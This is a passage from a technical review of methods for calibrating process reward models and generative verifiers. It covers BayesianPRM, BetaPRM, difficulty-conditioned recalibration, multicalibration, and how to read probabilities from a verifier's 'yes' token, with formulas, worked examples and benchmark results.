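where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts $g_m$, while $f_m$ is a network with random weights that never change. Each head therefore has to learn a correction to a different random function. On familiar partial solutions, the training data push all 20 scores towards similar values. On unfamiliar ones, more of the random functions should remain and the heads should differ. The heads are cheap, adding 0.48% to the number of parameters, but any error in $z$ itself affects all of them.

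Qiao and colleagues train the model and its heads on 80% of VisualPRM400K-v1.1, using ordinary cross-entropy on soft labels. On the other 20% they train a separate belief network, which receives $z$ and the 20 scores and outputs a weight $\alpha_m$ for each head. A head deserves more weight if its score explains the $K$ correct rollouts among $N = 16$ well. The measure is the binomial likelihood

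$$L_m = \binom{N}{K} r_m^K (1-r_m)^{N-K},$$

and training maximises

$$\sum_m \alpha_m \ln L_m - \beta_1 \sum_m \alpha_m \ln (M\alpha_m).$$

The second sum penalises unequal weights. For a single labelled partial solution, the best weights are proportional to $L_m^{1/\beta_1}$. Setting $\beta_1 = 1$ would give Bayes' rule with equal prior weights. Qiao and colleagues use 0.05, which raises each likelihood to the 20th power, as if the same success rate had come from 320 rollouts instead of 16. A new partial solution has no rollouts, so the network can only predict the weights that worked on average for similar partial solutions.

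The last step moves weight towards the lower scores, without any training:

$$\alpha'_m \propto \alpha_m\, e^{-r_m/\beta_2}, \qquad \tilde r = \sum_m \alpha'_m r_m.$$

With $\beta_2 = 0.05$, lowering a head's score by 0.05 multiplies its weight by 2.7 relative to the others.

The five scores from the earlier example illustrate each step. Suppose similar partial solutions in the 20% had an average success rate of 0.90, because their labels also come from the strong solver. Suppose also that the belief network has learned the best weights it can.

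| Head's score | Equal weights | Learned weights | After the downward shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 0.84 | 0.200 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| 0.88 | 0.200 | 0.387 | 0.527 |
| 0.91 | 0.200 | 0.606 | 0.453 |
| 0.95 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| **Combined score** | **0.880** | **0.898** | **0.893** |

The learned weights move the estimate closer to the strong solver's 0.90 and slightly further from the weak solver's 0.40. The downward shift then lowers it by only 0.005. No choice of $\beta_2$ could bring the estimate below 0.82, because a weighted mean can't be lower than the lowest score.

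When the scores lie close together, the shift is roughly their weighted variance divided by $\beta_2$. It becomes large only when the heads disagree. Five equally weighted heads with scores of 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 have a mean of 0.66, which the shift lowers to 0.30. Qiao and colleagues present the shift as the remedy for the solver gap, the part of the error that comes from labelling with one solver and predicting another. But the shift depends on disagreement, which seems more closely tied to unfamiliar problems than to the solver gap. A weak solver can fail on a routine problem that all 20 heads score near 0.9, where the shift would be small.

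### Results on four benchmarks

Qiao and colleagues tested BayesianPRM on four benchmarks with images, using InternVL3-8B as the solver. They compared BayesianPRM with a standard PRM built on the same model and trained with cross-entropy on all of VisualPRM400K-v1.1. The results are means over three training runs. The last column gives the upper limit $m(1-m)$ for a constant forecast, using the solver's single-attempt accuracy to estimate the mean success rate $m$.

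| Benchmark | Brier: standard PRM | BayesianPRM | ECE: standard PRM | BayesianPRM | Constant's Brier score, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 0.203 | 0.141 | 0.321 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| MathVerse (vision only) | 0.227 | 0.185 | 0.287 | 0.202 | 0.248 |
| MathVista | 0.170 | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.111 | 0.225 |
| MMStar | 0.236 | 0.209 | 0.270 | 0.220 | 0.224 |
| **Average** | **0.209** | **0.173** | **0.257** | **0.186** | **0.226** |

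BayesianPRM improves both Brier score and ECE on every benchmark. The gain in Brier score is about three times the standard deviation between training runs on MathVision, but only about one standard deviation on MathVista. On MMStar, the standard PRM scores worse than the constant's upper limit, and BayesianPRM beats that limit by only 0.015. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the solver, the average Brier score falls from 0.249 to 0.221 and ECE from 0.226 to 0.158.

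In separate ablations, removing either the learned weights or the downward shift worsened all four calibration measures on MathVision. Qiao and colleagues show these results only in charts, but they give exact figures for a different test, in which the PRM picks the highest-scoring of 16 solutions.

| Method | Accuracy of the chosen answers, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 54.96% |
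| Plain mean of the heads | 55.35% |
| Learned weights only | 55.74% |
| Downward shift only | 55.87% |
| Both (BayesianPRM) | 56.50% |

The plain mean is more accurate than the standard PRM on two of the four benchmarks and less accurate on the other two. The full method beats each reduced version on all four, usually by about a point or less, but accuracy on a single benchmark varies between training runs with a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points. Increasing the number of heads from 20 to 100 raised average accuracy only from 56.50% to 56.57%, as one would expect once shared errors dominate.

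We can learn little about calibration from these accuracies, and Qiao and colleagues don't report the Brier score or ECE of the plain mean. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement from 0.209 to 0.173 comes from having an ensemble and how much from the weighting.

### The downward shift is set by hand

Only the first set of weights is learned; the data don't determine the strength of the downward shift or whether it should be downward. Qiao and colleagues compared four values of $\beta_2$ by answer accuracy on the same four benchmarks they use for their main results. The value they adopted, 0.05, had the best average, but the milder 0.1 did better on MMStar (69.98% against 69.33%). They acknowledge that the best value varies between datasets and solvers, and that the correction works best when overestimates dominate.

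Subtracting the positive Brier score from the ordinary one leaves the squared error due to underestimates, which makes the cost of the method visible.

| Solver | Error from overestimates: standard PRM | BayesianPRM | Error from underestimates: standard PRM | BayesianPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.195 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.165 | 0.027 | 0.056 |

Underestimates grew for both solvers on all four benchmarks. This increase was worth accepting because overestimates were much larger at the start, and they still make up most of the error. The shift may not be the only cause of the increase, but it is the only component designed to lower scores.

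If the current solver is stronger than the one that produced the labels, the scores could already be too low. For example, if three equally weighted heads give 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 and the true success probability is 0.70, the shift lowers the combined score from 0.55 to 0.46 and raises the squared error from 0.023 to 0.055. Qiao and colleagues report no test in which underestimates dominate. A small set of rollouts from the current solver would show whether to correct the scores up or down. When Qiao and colleagues gave the belief network labels from the current solver, BayesianPRM's average Brier score was 0.123.

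### BetaPRM gets a spread from one model

An ensemble measures uncertainty by comparing heads. BetaPRM instead reads it from the Beta distribution that a single model learns from rollout counts. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, take the mean $\mu$ from the logits of "Yes" and "No", as in an ordinary PRM. An extra linear output gives the concentration $\kappa$, which controls how narrow the distribution is. Its standard deviation is

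$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For two partial solutions with $\mu = 0.8$, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.18, and a concentration of 40 gives 0.06. An ordinary PRM would give both the same score, without indicating that the first estimate is less certain.

The training loss has an extra term proportional to $|\mu - K/N|\,\kappa$, which adjusts only the concentration. The term is never negative and grows with $\kappa$, so it can only lower the concentration or leave it unchanged, although Li and colleagues describe it as encouraging high concentration when the prediction matches the observed rate. Even when the predicted success probability is exactly right, noise in the rollouts usually keeps the term above zero. At a success probability of 0.5, the rate from 16 rollouts differs from the truth by about 0.10 on average. The predicted distributions are therefore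 likely to be wider than the count data alone justify.

In Li and colleagues' own tests, BetaPRM chose better answers from 16 candidates than a standard PRM did. Averaged over four benchmarks, the gains ranged from 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points for PRMs built on four different models. BetaPRM detected wrong steps about as well as the standard PRM. But besides using $\mu$, its selection rule subtracted a penalty for every step whose standard deviation exceeded a threshold. Li and colleagues chose the penalty and threshold from 15 combinations but don't say which problems they used to choose them. The standard PRM had no such settings. They also don't report how well $\mu$ alone selects answers. Some of the gains come from few problems. All the selection accuracies on OlympiadBench are multiples of 1/150, so a gain of four points there is probably six problems.

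They also used the spread to decide when to stop generating candidates. To test the learned spread, they compared BetaPRM with a standard PRM that used $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ as its spread. BetaPRM was more accurate in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and used fewer tokens in seven. Here too, the two systems differ in $\mu$ as well as in the spread. Comparing BetaPRM with a version that computed the simpler spread from the same $\mu$ would have isolated the contribution of $\kappa$.

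Li and colleagues report no Brier score or ECE. Qiao and colleagues retrained BetaPRM from its released code and measured both.

| Average over four benchmarks | Standard PRM | BetaPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, InternVL3-8B as solver | 0.209 | 0.225 |
| ECE | 0.257 | 0.286 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answers | 54.96% | 55.65% |
| Brier score, Qwen3-VL-8B as solver | 0.249 | 0.264 |
| ECE | 0.226 | 0.251 |
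| Accuracy of the chosen answers | 52.24% | 52.35% |

The two papers are compatible, because BetaPRM can rank solutions somewhat better while its central forecasts are worse. Qiao and colleagues were testing a rival method, and the differences in Brier score on individual benchmarks are mostly no larger than the variation between training runs. Still, BetaPRM's Brier score was higher (worse) on all four benchmarks for both solvers, so there is no sign that it is better calibrated.

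The loss itself may contribute. Cross-entropy on soft labels always rewards predicting the mean success rate, while the loss on counts is guaranteed to do so only if the success probabilities of similar partial solutions follow a Beta distribution. Like the five heads in the first example, BetaPRM estimates success for the solver that produced its labels. A narrow distribution around 0.9 can accurately describe that solver and still exclude a weaker solver's success rate of 0.4. Neither paper checks how often the observed success rate falls inside the predicted range.

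### Ensembles that score whole responses

For models that score whole responses, *RewardUQ* (2026) systematically compares an ensemble of small heads, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, a method that randomly switches off parts of a model, and a single linear head with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty. All four predict which of two responses people prefer, rather than whether a response is correct.

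No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more, and methods that keep the model's inner layers fixed gained most from starting with a model already trained as a reward model. *RewardUQ* analyses calibration in its main results for two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. With both, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 on the RewardBench test set, so the ensembles had no clear advantage over the single Bayesian head. The results may be similar partly because *RewardUQ* first required an ECE below 0.05 on validation data when selecting each method's settings.

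Models trained on pairs have an arbitrary zero point, which causes a further problem in an ensemble. Two heads can agree completely about the preference while their raw scores for each response differ by 10, so the standard deviation wrongly suggests great uncertainty. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. This makes the spread meaningful, but it also centres the scores for easy and hard problems on the same value. The penalty therefore suppresses the differences between problems that a success forecast needs.

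*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) deals with shared errors more directly, in an ensemble of language models that judge whether answers are correct. It estimates how strongly the judges in each pair depend on each other and adjusts their weights accordingly. The paper fits the settings on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and evaluates on another 500. The labels used for fitting record whether the model under test answered each question correctly. BayesianPRM's main experiments had no such labels and had to use a downward shift of fixed strength instead.

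## Does it help to make the correction depend on difficulty?

Suppose a PRM gives a score of 0.9 to many partial solutions, which succeed 90% of the time on easy problems and 30% of the time on hard ones. In the calibration set, 80% of the partial solutions with this score belong to easy problems, so a curve fitted to the score alone predicts a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. On a new set where 20% belong to easy problems, the true success rate at the same score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The curve overestimates success by 0.36, although neither the PRM nor the solver has changed.

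Difficulty-conditioned recalibration would fit one value for easy problems, 0.9, and another for hard ones, 0.3. Both are right on either set. In general, for a score $r$ and difficulty $d$,

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid r) = \sum_d \Pr(d \mid r)\,\Pr(\text{success} \mid r, d).$$

A common curve estimates the left-hand side, which changes with the mix of difficulties. Separate curves estimate $\Pr(\text{success} \mid r, d)$ and stay accurate as long as that probability doesn't change. It can change if the hard problems in a new set are harder than those in the old one. If the success rate on those hard problems is only 5%, the separate curves predict an average success rate of 0.42, while the actual rate is 0.22. This error is large, but much smaller than the common curve's.

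Conditioning can also help when the mix stays the same. The variation in success probability among partial solutions with equal scores has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(p \mid r) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[p \mid r,d] \mid r\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p \mid r,d) \mid r\big].$$

After recalibration on the score alone, the squared error includes both the differences in success rate between difficulty levels at the same score and the variation in outcomes within each level. Making the correction depend on difficulty removes the first part, which is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.058 in the calibration set above. That part would be close to zero for a process reward model (PRM) whose scores already reflected difficulty.

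### Where the difficulty estimate comes from

| Estimate | Cost | Available for a new problem? | Specific to the solver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty levels in a benchmark | None | No, only for graded problems | No |
| The solver's pass rate | Several full solutions, checked against the answer | No, because nobody has the answer yet | Yes |
| Agreement among the solver's answers | Several full solutions, without checking | Yes | Yes, if the same solver writes them |
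| A predictor on hidden states | Rollouts for training, then almost nothing | Yes | Only if trained on this solver's results |
| Step position | None | Yes | Only indirectly |

Benchmark levels, such as the five in MATH, record how hard a problem is for people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) points to evidence that language models find some tasks easy that people find hard, and vice versa. The levels are still useful for a first analysis because they come with the benchmark.

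The solver's pass rate is the right measure of difficulty, but anyone who can check the answers to a new problem has little need of a forecast. The pass rate is mainly useful on the calibration set, for grouping problems or training a predictor. Using the same rollouts to group problems and to measure success, however, can make a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated. Suppose every partial solution has a success probability of exactly 0.5 and the forecaster says 0.5. With eight rollouts each, 36% of the partial solutions will have three or fewer successes, and their average success rate will be 0.31. Anyone who treats these as the hard cases will conclude that the forecaster overestimates success on them by 0.19. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* mentions the same kind of artefact as the simplest explanation for the "hard-easy effect", the finding that people are overconfident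 on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. Grouping problems with one set of rollouts and measuring success with another avoids the artefact.

Agreement needs no correct answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, sampled eight solutions to each problem and computed the entropy of the final answers, divided by its maximum:

$$\text{difficulty} = -\frac{1}{\ln 8}\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

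where $p_j$ is the share of solutions that end in answer $j$. Eight identical answers give 0 and eight different ones give 1. Six identical answers and two stray ones give 0.35. Zhou and colleagues used one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for every problem, so their estimate was cheap but not specific to each solver.

Agreement among a model's answers can be a misleading measure of difficulty on the hardest problems. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) looked at problems that Qwen3-8B failed in all 16 attempts and found that the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Such problems would count as easy under the entropy formula, so the correction would raise forecasts that should be close to zero.

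A predictor on hidden states is a small network that reads a model's internal representation of the problem and estimates the solver's success rate. The fine-tuned quantile head of Park and colleagues and the optimal-transport method of Ma and colleagues can already do something similar implicitly. Before the first step, a perfect estimate of the problem's difficulty for the solver is the same as the success probability, so the PRM's score adds no information. The score becomes useful later, when the solver may have found the key idea of a hard problem or made a mistake on an easy one.

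Step position should matter, since a score of 0.9 is stronger evidence of success near the end of an attempt than near the start. But position also roughly indicates difficulty, since an attempt still unfinished at step 30 is probably on a hard problem. A curve fitted to position mixes the two effects, and their relative size may differ between datasets.

All these estimates put some problems in the wrong group, and these mistakes can greatly weaken the correction. Suppose that, in the opening example, the estimate is right for 80% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones. In the calibration set, partial solutions labelled easy then succeed 86% of the time and those labelled hard 60%, because half of those labelled hard come from easy problems. Applied to the new set, these two values give an average forecast of 0.68, while the true success rate is still 0.42. The correction removes only about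 a quarter of the common curve's overestimate.

### One curve per group, or one formula for all

The simplest design fits a separate Platt or isotonic curve to each difficulty group, but it quickly runs short of data. A calibration set of 500 problems split into five equal groups has 100 problems in each, and perhaps only a few dozen of those have partial solutions near a given score.

Shrinkage pulls the estimate for a small group towards the common curve. If $n$ is the number of independent cases in the group, the combined estimate is

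$$\frac{n \times \text{group estimate} + k \times \text{common estimate}}{n + k}.$$

The best $k$ is the variance of the success rates within a group divided by the variance of the true group averages around the common curve. Suppose $k = 2$, the group estimate is 0.30 and the common estimate is 0.78. The shrunken estimate is then 0.54 for a group with two cases, 0.38 with ten and 0.32 with fifty. The common estimate is usually too high for hard problems, so shrinkage leaves some overestimation when the calibration set has few of them. This is normally acceptable, because an estimate from two cases alone could be much further off.

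Regression on score and difficulty together uses the data more economically. Let $\ell$ be the logit of the score and $h$ the difficulty, here 0 for easy and 1 for hard. Platt scaling with one more term is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ell + b + ch)}}.$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = -3.04$, a score of 0.9 stays at 0.9 for an easy problem and becomes 0.30 for a hard one. For hard problems, 0.99 becomes 0.83 and 0.5 becomes 0.05. The formula needs less data than separate curves because partial solutions at every score help to estimate $c$. It assumes that difficulty shifts the logit by the same amount at every score. Adding a term in $\ell h$ lets the slope vary with difficulty as well.

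A network that reads the input can also supply the correction. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained one to predict a temperature from a language model's hidden states. It learned from many labelled question-answering tasks and then predicted a temperature for a new task that had no labels. A prior distribution that peaked at 1, the temperature that changes nothing, gently discouraged extreme corrections. Averaging the predicted temperatures over all questions in a task calibrated slightly better than using a separate temperature for each question, presumably because single predictions are noisy. For a PRM, the network would also have to predict an intercept, because no temperature moves a score across 0.5.

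### Many overlapping groups

Difficulty is only one way to group partial solutions. A PRM might also overestimate success in geometry, or after step 20, and these groups can overlap. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), requires predictions to be calibrated, within a tolerance, for every group on a chosen list. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied the idea to language models. A model could, for example, be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals but look calibrated on average.

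The standard procedure repeats one operation:

1. Divide the forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast with the success rate in every combination of group and bin.
2. Where the gap exceeds the tolerance, shift all forecasts in that combination by the gap.
3. Recompute the bins and continue until no large gap remains.

Shifting a share $s$ of the cases by their average gap $g$ lowers the Brier score on the fitting data by $s g^2$. If every shift covers at least 5% of the cases and corrects a gap of at least 0.1, each lowers the score by at least 0.0005, so a procedure that starts from 0.15 must stop after at most 300 shifts. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that every shift makes the predictor more complex. To correct new cases, the software stores the shifts and applies them in the same order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them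 All* (2024) describes.

A forecaster calibrated within each difficulty group stays calibrated when the mix of groups changes, provided that the success rate at a given forecast and difficulty stays the same. The common curve in the opening example lacks this property. But the groups have to be large, and the software has to be able to identify which groups a new case belongs to.

Multicalibration has had mixed results in practice. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites a finding by Hansen and colleagues that correcting finished models this way had limited effect on tabular data. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), ordinary methods such as isotonic regression sometimes come closer to multicalibration than a separate multicalibration step does, and that step uses data that could have trained the model.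 For a PRM with a few difficulty groups that don't overlap, a separate correction curve for each group, with shrinkage, is probably enough.

### Finding the groups in the data

Every method so far requires someone to name the relevant groups, or at least the relevant variable. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) instead try to discover the groups. They target errors that cancel out when averaged, because some inputs with a given confidence succeed more often than that confidence implies and others less often.

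The method first computes a residual for each labelled case, which is the outcome (0 or 1) minus the confidence. A small network maps the language model's hidden states to a new representation. For any input, the method then averages the residuals of nearby training cases in that representation, giving closer ones more weight. A clearly negative average indicates overconfidence in that region, and a clearly positive one indicates underconfidence. Training maximizes the squares of these local averages. When overconfident and underconfident cases are close together, their residuals cancel, so the network learns to separate them.

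The network could put every case in its own neighbourhood, where the "average" would be a single noisy residual. To discourage this, a penalty applies when the total weight $m$ of a neighbourhood falls below 20. For a fixed representation, the variance of a local average is at most $0.25/m$. At $m = 20$ the standard deviation can reach 0.11, so a miscalibration of 0.05 in one small neighbourhood could easily be chance. The bound doesn't cover the extra error from learning the representation on the same residuals.

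Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested twelve base language models, without instruction tuning, on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the worse of the two regions the method found had a calibration error (smoothed ECE) at least 0.06 above the overall figure. These regions contained 41% of the test cases on average. In many other combinations, the method found little beyond the general bias.

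They also repeated the search on six combinations after shuffling the labels. The gap for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between two responses, was 0.135 with real labels and 0.063 with shuffled ones. They attribute the variation in the shuffled runs to chance, but another cause seems likely. After shuffling, the expected residual is the average outcome minus the confidence, so the network can still separate confident cases from unconfident ones. Part of the 0.135 may therefore be an error that a score-only curve could find. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the gap was 0.124 with real labels and 0.025 with shuffled ones, so such an error could account for much less of the gap.

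The method corrects the confidence by moving it towards 0 or 1 according to the local average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall, but they were less consistent within the discovered regions and often harmed cases that were already well calibrated. The local correction reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without harming the well-calibrated cases. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region grew as miscalibration varied more across inputs. The results come from held-out cases, but the method's own estimates define the regions, which favours it in this comparison.

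None of these tasks involves a reward model that predicts a solver's success. Three of the datasets are multiple-choice tests, where the confidence is the model's probability for its preferred option, and in HH-RLHF the model predicts which response people prefer. The discovered regions may not correspond to difficulty either. On MMLU-Pro they span subjects, and the study doesn't explain what makes a region miscalibrated. The datasets have 12,000 to 193,000 cases, whereas calibration sets for PRMs may cover only a few hundred independent problems. With so few problems, using a few groups chosen in advance seems safer than using discovered regions.

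### Evidence from reward models and verifiers

No published study appears to compare using the same correction for every problem with using one that depends on difficulty, whether for a PRM, an ORM or a verifier. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who measured how verifiers' verdicts change with problem difficulty. They used 14 open models and GPT-4o, each as both solver and verifier. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning and ended with "correct" or "incorrect", so the study measured verdicts rather than probabilities. Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty as its average pass rate across all 15 models, with each model generating 64 solutions per problem.

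Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct solutions on easier problems. The share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty, although two reasoning models also rejected more of them on easier problems. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answer is more often wrong on hard problems. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems, its own answer was wrong.

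The consequence for calibration follows from Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the share of a solver's solutions that are correct, $A$ the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and $B$ the share of incorrect ones that it accepts. An accepted solution is then correct with probability

$$\frac{\pi A}{\pi A + (1-\pi)B}.$$

The values here are invented but follow the observed pattern, with $B = 0.4$ throughout. For easy problems with $\pi = 0.9$ and $A = 0.9$, an accepted solution is correct 95% of the time. For hard problems with $\pi = 0.2$ and $A = 0.7$, it is correct 30% of the time. Raising $A$ to 0.9 for the hard problems would increase this to only 36%, so most of the difference comes from $\pi$. Zhou and colleagues chose four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem where possible, so these probabilities can't be calculated directly from their samples.

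How well a verifier detects errors depends on the solver as well as the problem. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the incorrect solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by $A/B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the fractions of correct and incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. This ratio is at most 1/0.32 = 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 1/0.83 = 1.2 for Qwen3-32B's. An ORM correction that only shifts the logit assumes the same ratio for every solver, so it would be wrong for at least one of two solvers that differ this much.

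Solvers' confidence in their own answers can err in opposite directions on easier and harder problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a model trained by reinforcement learning to state calibrated confidence. Its confidence was too low on MATH-500 and too high on two harder sets, AIME 2026 and MinervaMath, where it exceeded accuracy by 23 points. A single correction curve fitted to all three sets would have to compromise, because the same stated confidence should be raised on MATH-500 and lowered on the other two.

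Park and colleagues found that PRMs overestimate success much more on AIME than on MATH500, but AIME problems differ from MATH problems in source and style as well as difficulty. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that difficulty-conditioned recalibration would improve PRM forecasts. It is still plausible, because almost all MATH500 problems receive nearly the same score before the first step, while the solver's success rate very likely varies widely among them.

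A direct test would take little effort because Park and colleagues' public calibration data already contain success rates for partial solutions to MATH problems, and MATH assigns every problem a difficulty level. One could fit a common Platt curve, separate curves for the five levels and a joint regression, then compare their Brier scores on held-out problems within each level. Refitting on mostly easy problems and testing on mostly hard ones would show whether the success rate at a given score and level is stable enough for the correction to carry over.

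## How is a probability read from a generative verifier's "yes" token?

Unlike an ordinary reward model, which outputs a number, a generative verifier outputs text, so developers first have to get a number from it. They usually ask the verifier whether the solution is correct and take the probability that its next token (a word or word fragment) is "yes". Small choices in how they read this probability can change it by a factor of two before any recalibration.

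### The direct form

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, introduced this approach for trained verifiers under the name GenRM. They fine-tuned language models on problems with finished solutions, each followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The next token in the training text was "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one. For a problem $x$ and a solution $y$, the score is

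$$r = \Pr(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, \text{question}).$$

The verifier is trained with the usual next-token cross-entropy loss, so its score should behave like that of an ORM trained with cross-entropy.

The probability of "yes" depends on the training mix, as an ORM's score does. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues always trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, but without a verifier, their solver answered 73% of GSM8K problems and 28% of MATH problems correctly. Correcting for these shares with the same shift used for an ORM would add 0.99 to every logit on GSM8K and subtract 0.94 on MATH, so a score of 0.5 would become 0.73 on GSM8K and 0.28 on MATH.

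### Raw and normalised scores

Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" a probability of 0.05. The other 0.50 belongs to tokens such as "The", which would begin a sentence. GenRM uses the raw probability, 0.45. Dividing by the total for the two answers gives 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.90 instead. In general, the normalised score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \ell_{\text{yes}} - \ell_{\text{no}},$$

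where $\ell$ stands for a token's logit. All other tokens cancel out, which leaves the same formula as for a PRM with "good" and "bad" logits.

The raw score equals the normalised score times the total probability of the two answers, here 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. It can be low because the verifier rates the solution as unlikely to be correct or because the verifier is likely to start its reply with another word. The two scores can therefore rank solutions differently. A second solution with 0.60 for "yes" and 0.35 for "no" has a higher raw score than the first (0.60 against 0.45) but a lower normalised score (0.63 against 0.90).

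For a fine-tuned verifier the two scores should nearly agree, because training moves almost all the probability to "Yes" and "No". The choice matters more for a general model that is only prompted to verify. The normalised score is then the better basis for a probability, but the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" is also worth recording. Probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0001 also normalise to 0.90, even though a verifier with those probabilities would almost never reply with either word.

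### Token variants and the wording of the question

"Yes", "yes", "YES" and "Yes" with a leading space are usually different tokens, so the software should add up their probabilities before normalising. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this for "True" and "False". Matching tokens by their first letters is risky because it can also count other words. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) found 765 tokens in Google's Gemma 3 vocabulary that a naive search for "no" would count, including "not" and "November".

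The mistake had little effect in their tests, where three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judged their own solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. Switching between first-letter and exact matching changed the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) by at most 0.0011. Using only the 20 most probable tokens, often all that a commercial service returns, changed it by less than 0.0001. AUROC measures only ranking, but these small changes suggest that the verdict words already had nearly all the probability.

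Reading the wrong position is a more serious error. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a judge that had to answer with one of four letters. The letter was not always the first token, and at the position where the researchers read the probabilities, the alternatives to the chosen letter were mostly punctuation. The other three letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30, which correspond to probabilities below one in ten billion. A normalised score from that position would be almost exactly 1, regardless of the judge's assessment of the case.

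The question also determines what the probability refers to. GenRM's question is about the final answer. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) ask whether the next step contains an error, so the score for a correct step is the probability of "no". Neither probability is the chance that a particular solver will succeed from the current point in the solution. Recalibration on rollouts can turn either one into a forecast of that chance, with the limits that apply to any PRM that judges steps. Li and colleagues avoid the mismatch in BetaPRM by training its "Yes" and "No" logits on rollout counts.

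Rewording the verification question can change a model's calibration. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, models checked their own answers to ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. Changing the prompt improved the calibration of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, lowering its ECE from 0.339 to 0.320, but worsened that of Phi-2, raising its ECE from 0.064 to 0.080. A calibration curve is therefore specific to the prompt as well as the verifier.

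If the question lists its options, their order also affects the probability. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter judge every question with its options in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Without this averaging, the judge's accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points on PPE, a collection of model answers to mathematics, code and other tasks.

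### When the verifier reasons first

GenRM also has a version that writes out a check of the solution before it answers. The score is then

$$r_v = \Pr(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v, \text{question}),$$

where $v$ is the written argument. If the argument ends by pointing out an arithmetic mistake, "No" is almost certain to follow. The probability therefore describes how well "Yes" fits this argument, and another argument about the same solution might lead to the opposite verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* puts it well: the verdict token transcribes a commitment that the judge has already made in prose.

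In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this narrowing on RewardBench, a set of human preferences between responses. They asked judges for a score from 1 to 9, rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and computed the standard deviation of the token probabilities. Reasoning reduced it from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B. The distribution narrowed with reasoning in every setting they report.

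To get back the verifier's overall probability, we have to average over the arguments it might have written:

$$\Pr(\text{Yes} \mid x, y) = \sum_v \Pr(v \mid x, y)\, r_v \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_{v_i}.$$

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues sample $K = 32$ arguments and call the average "majority voting", although it averages probabilities and doesn't count votes. In practice the average can be nearly identical to the share of "yes" votes. The averages they report for three incorrect solutions are 0.0015, 0.2498 and 0.438. Each is within 0.002 of a multiple of 1/32 (0/32, 8/32 and 14/32), as we would expect if almost every argument had ended with a probability very close to 0 or 1. Three hand-picked examples can't establish how common this is, but they show that a single argument's score can reveal little about the verifier's uncertainty. For the third solution, a single argument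 would probably have given a score near 0 or 1 rather than 0.438.

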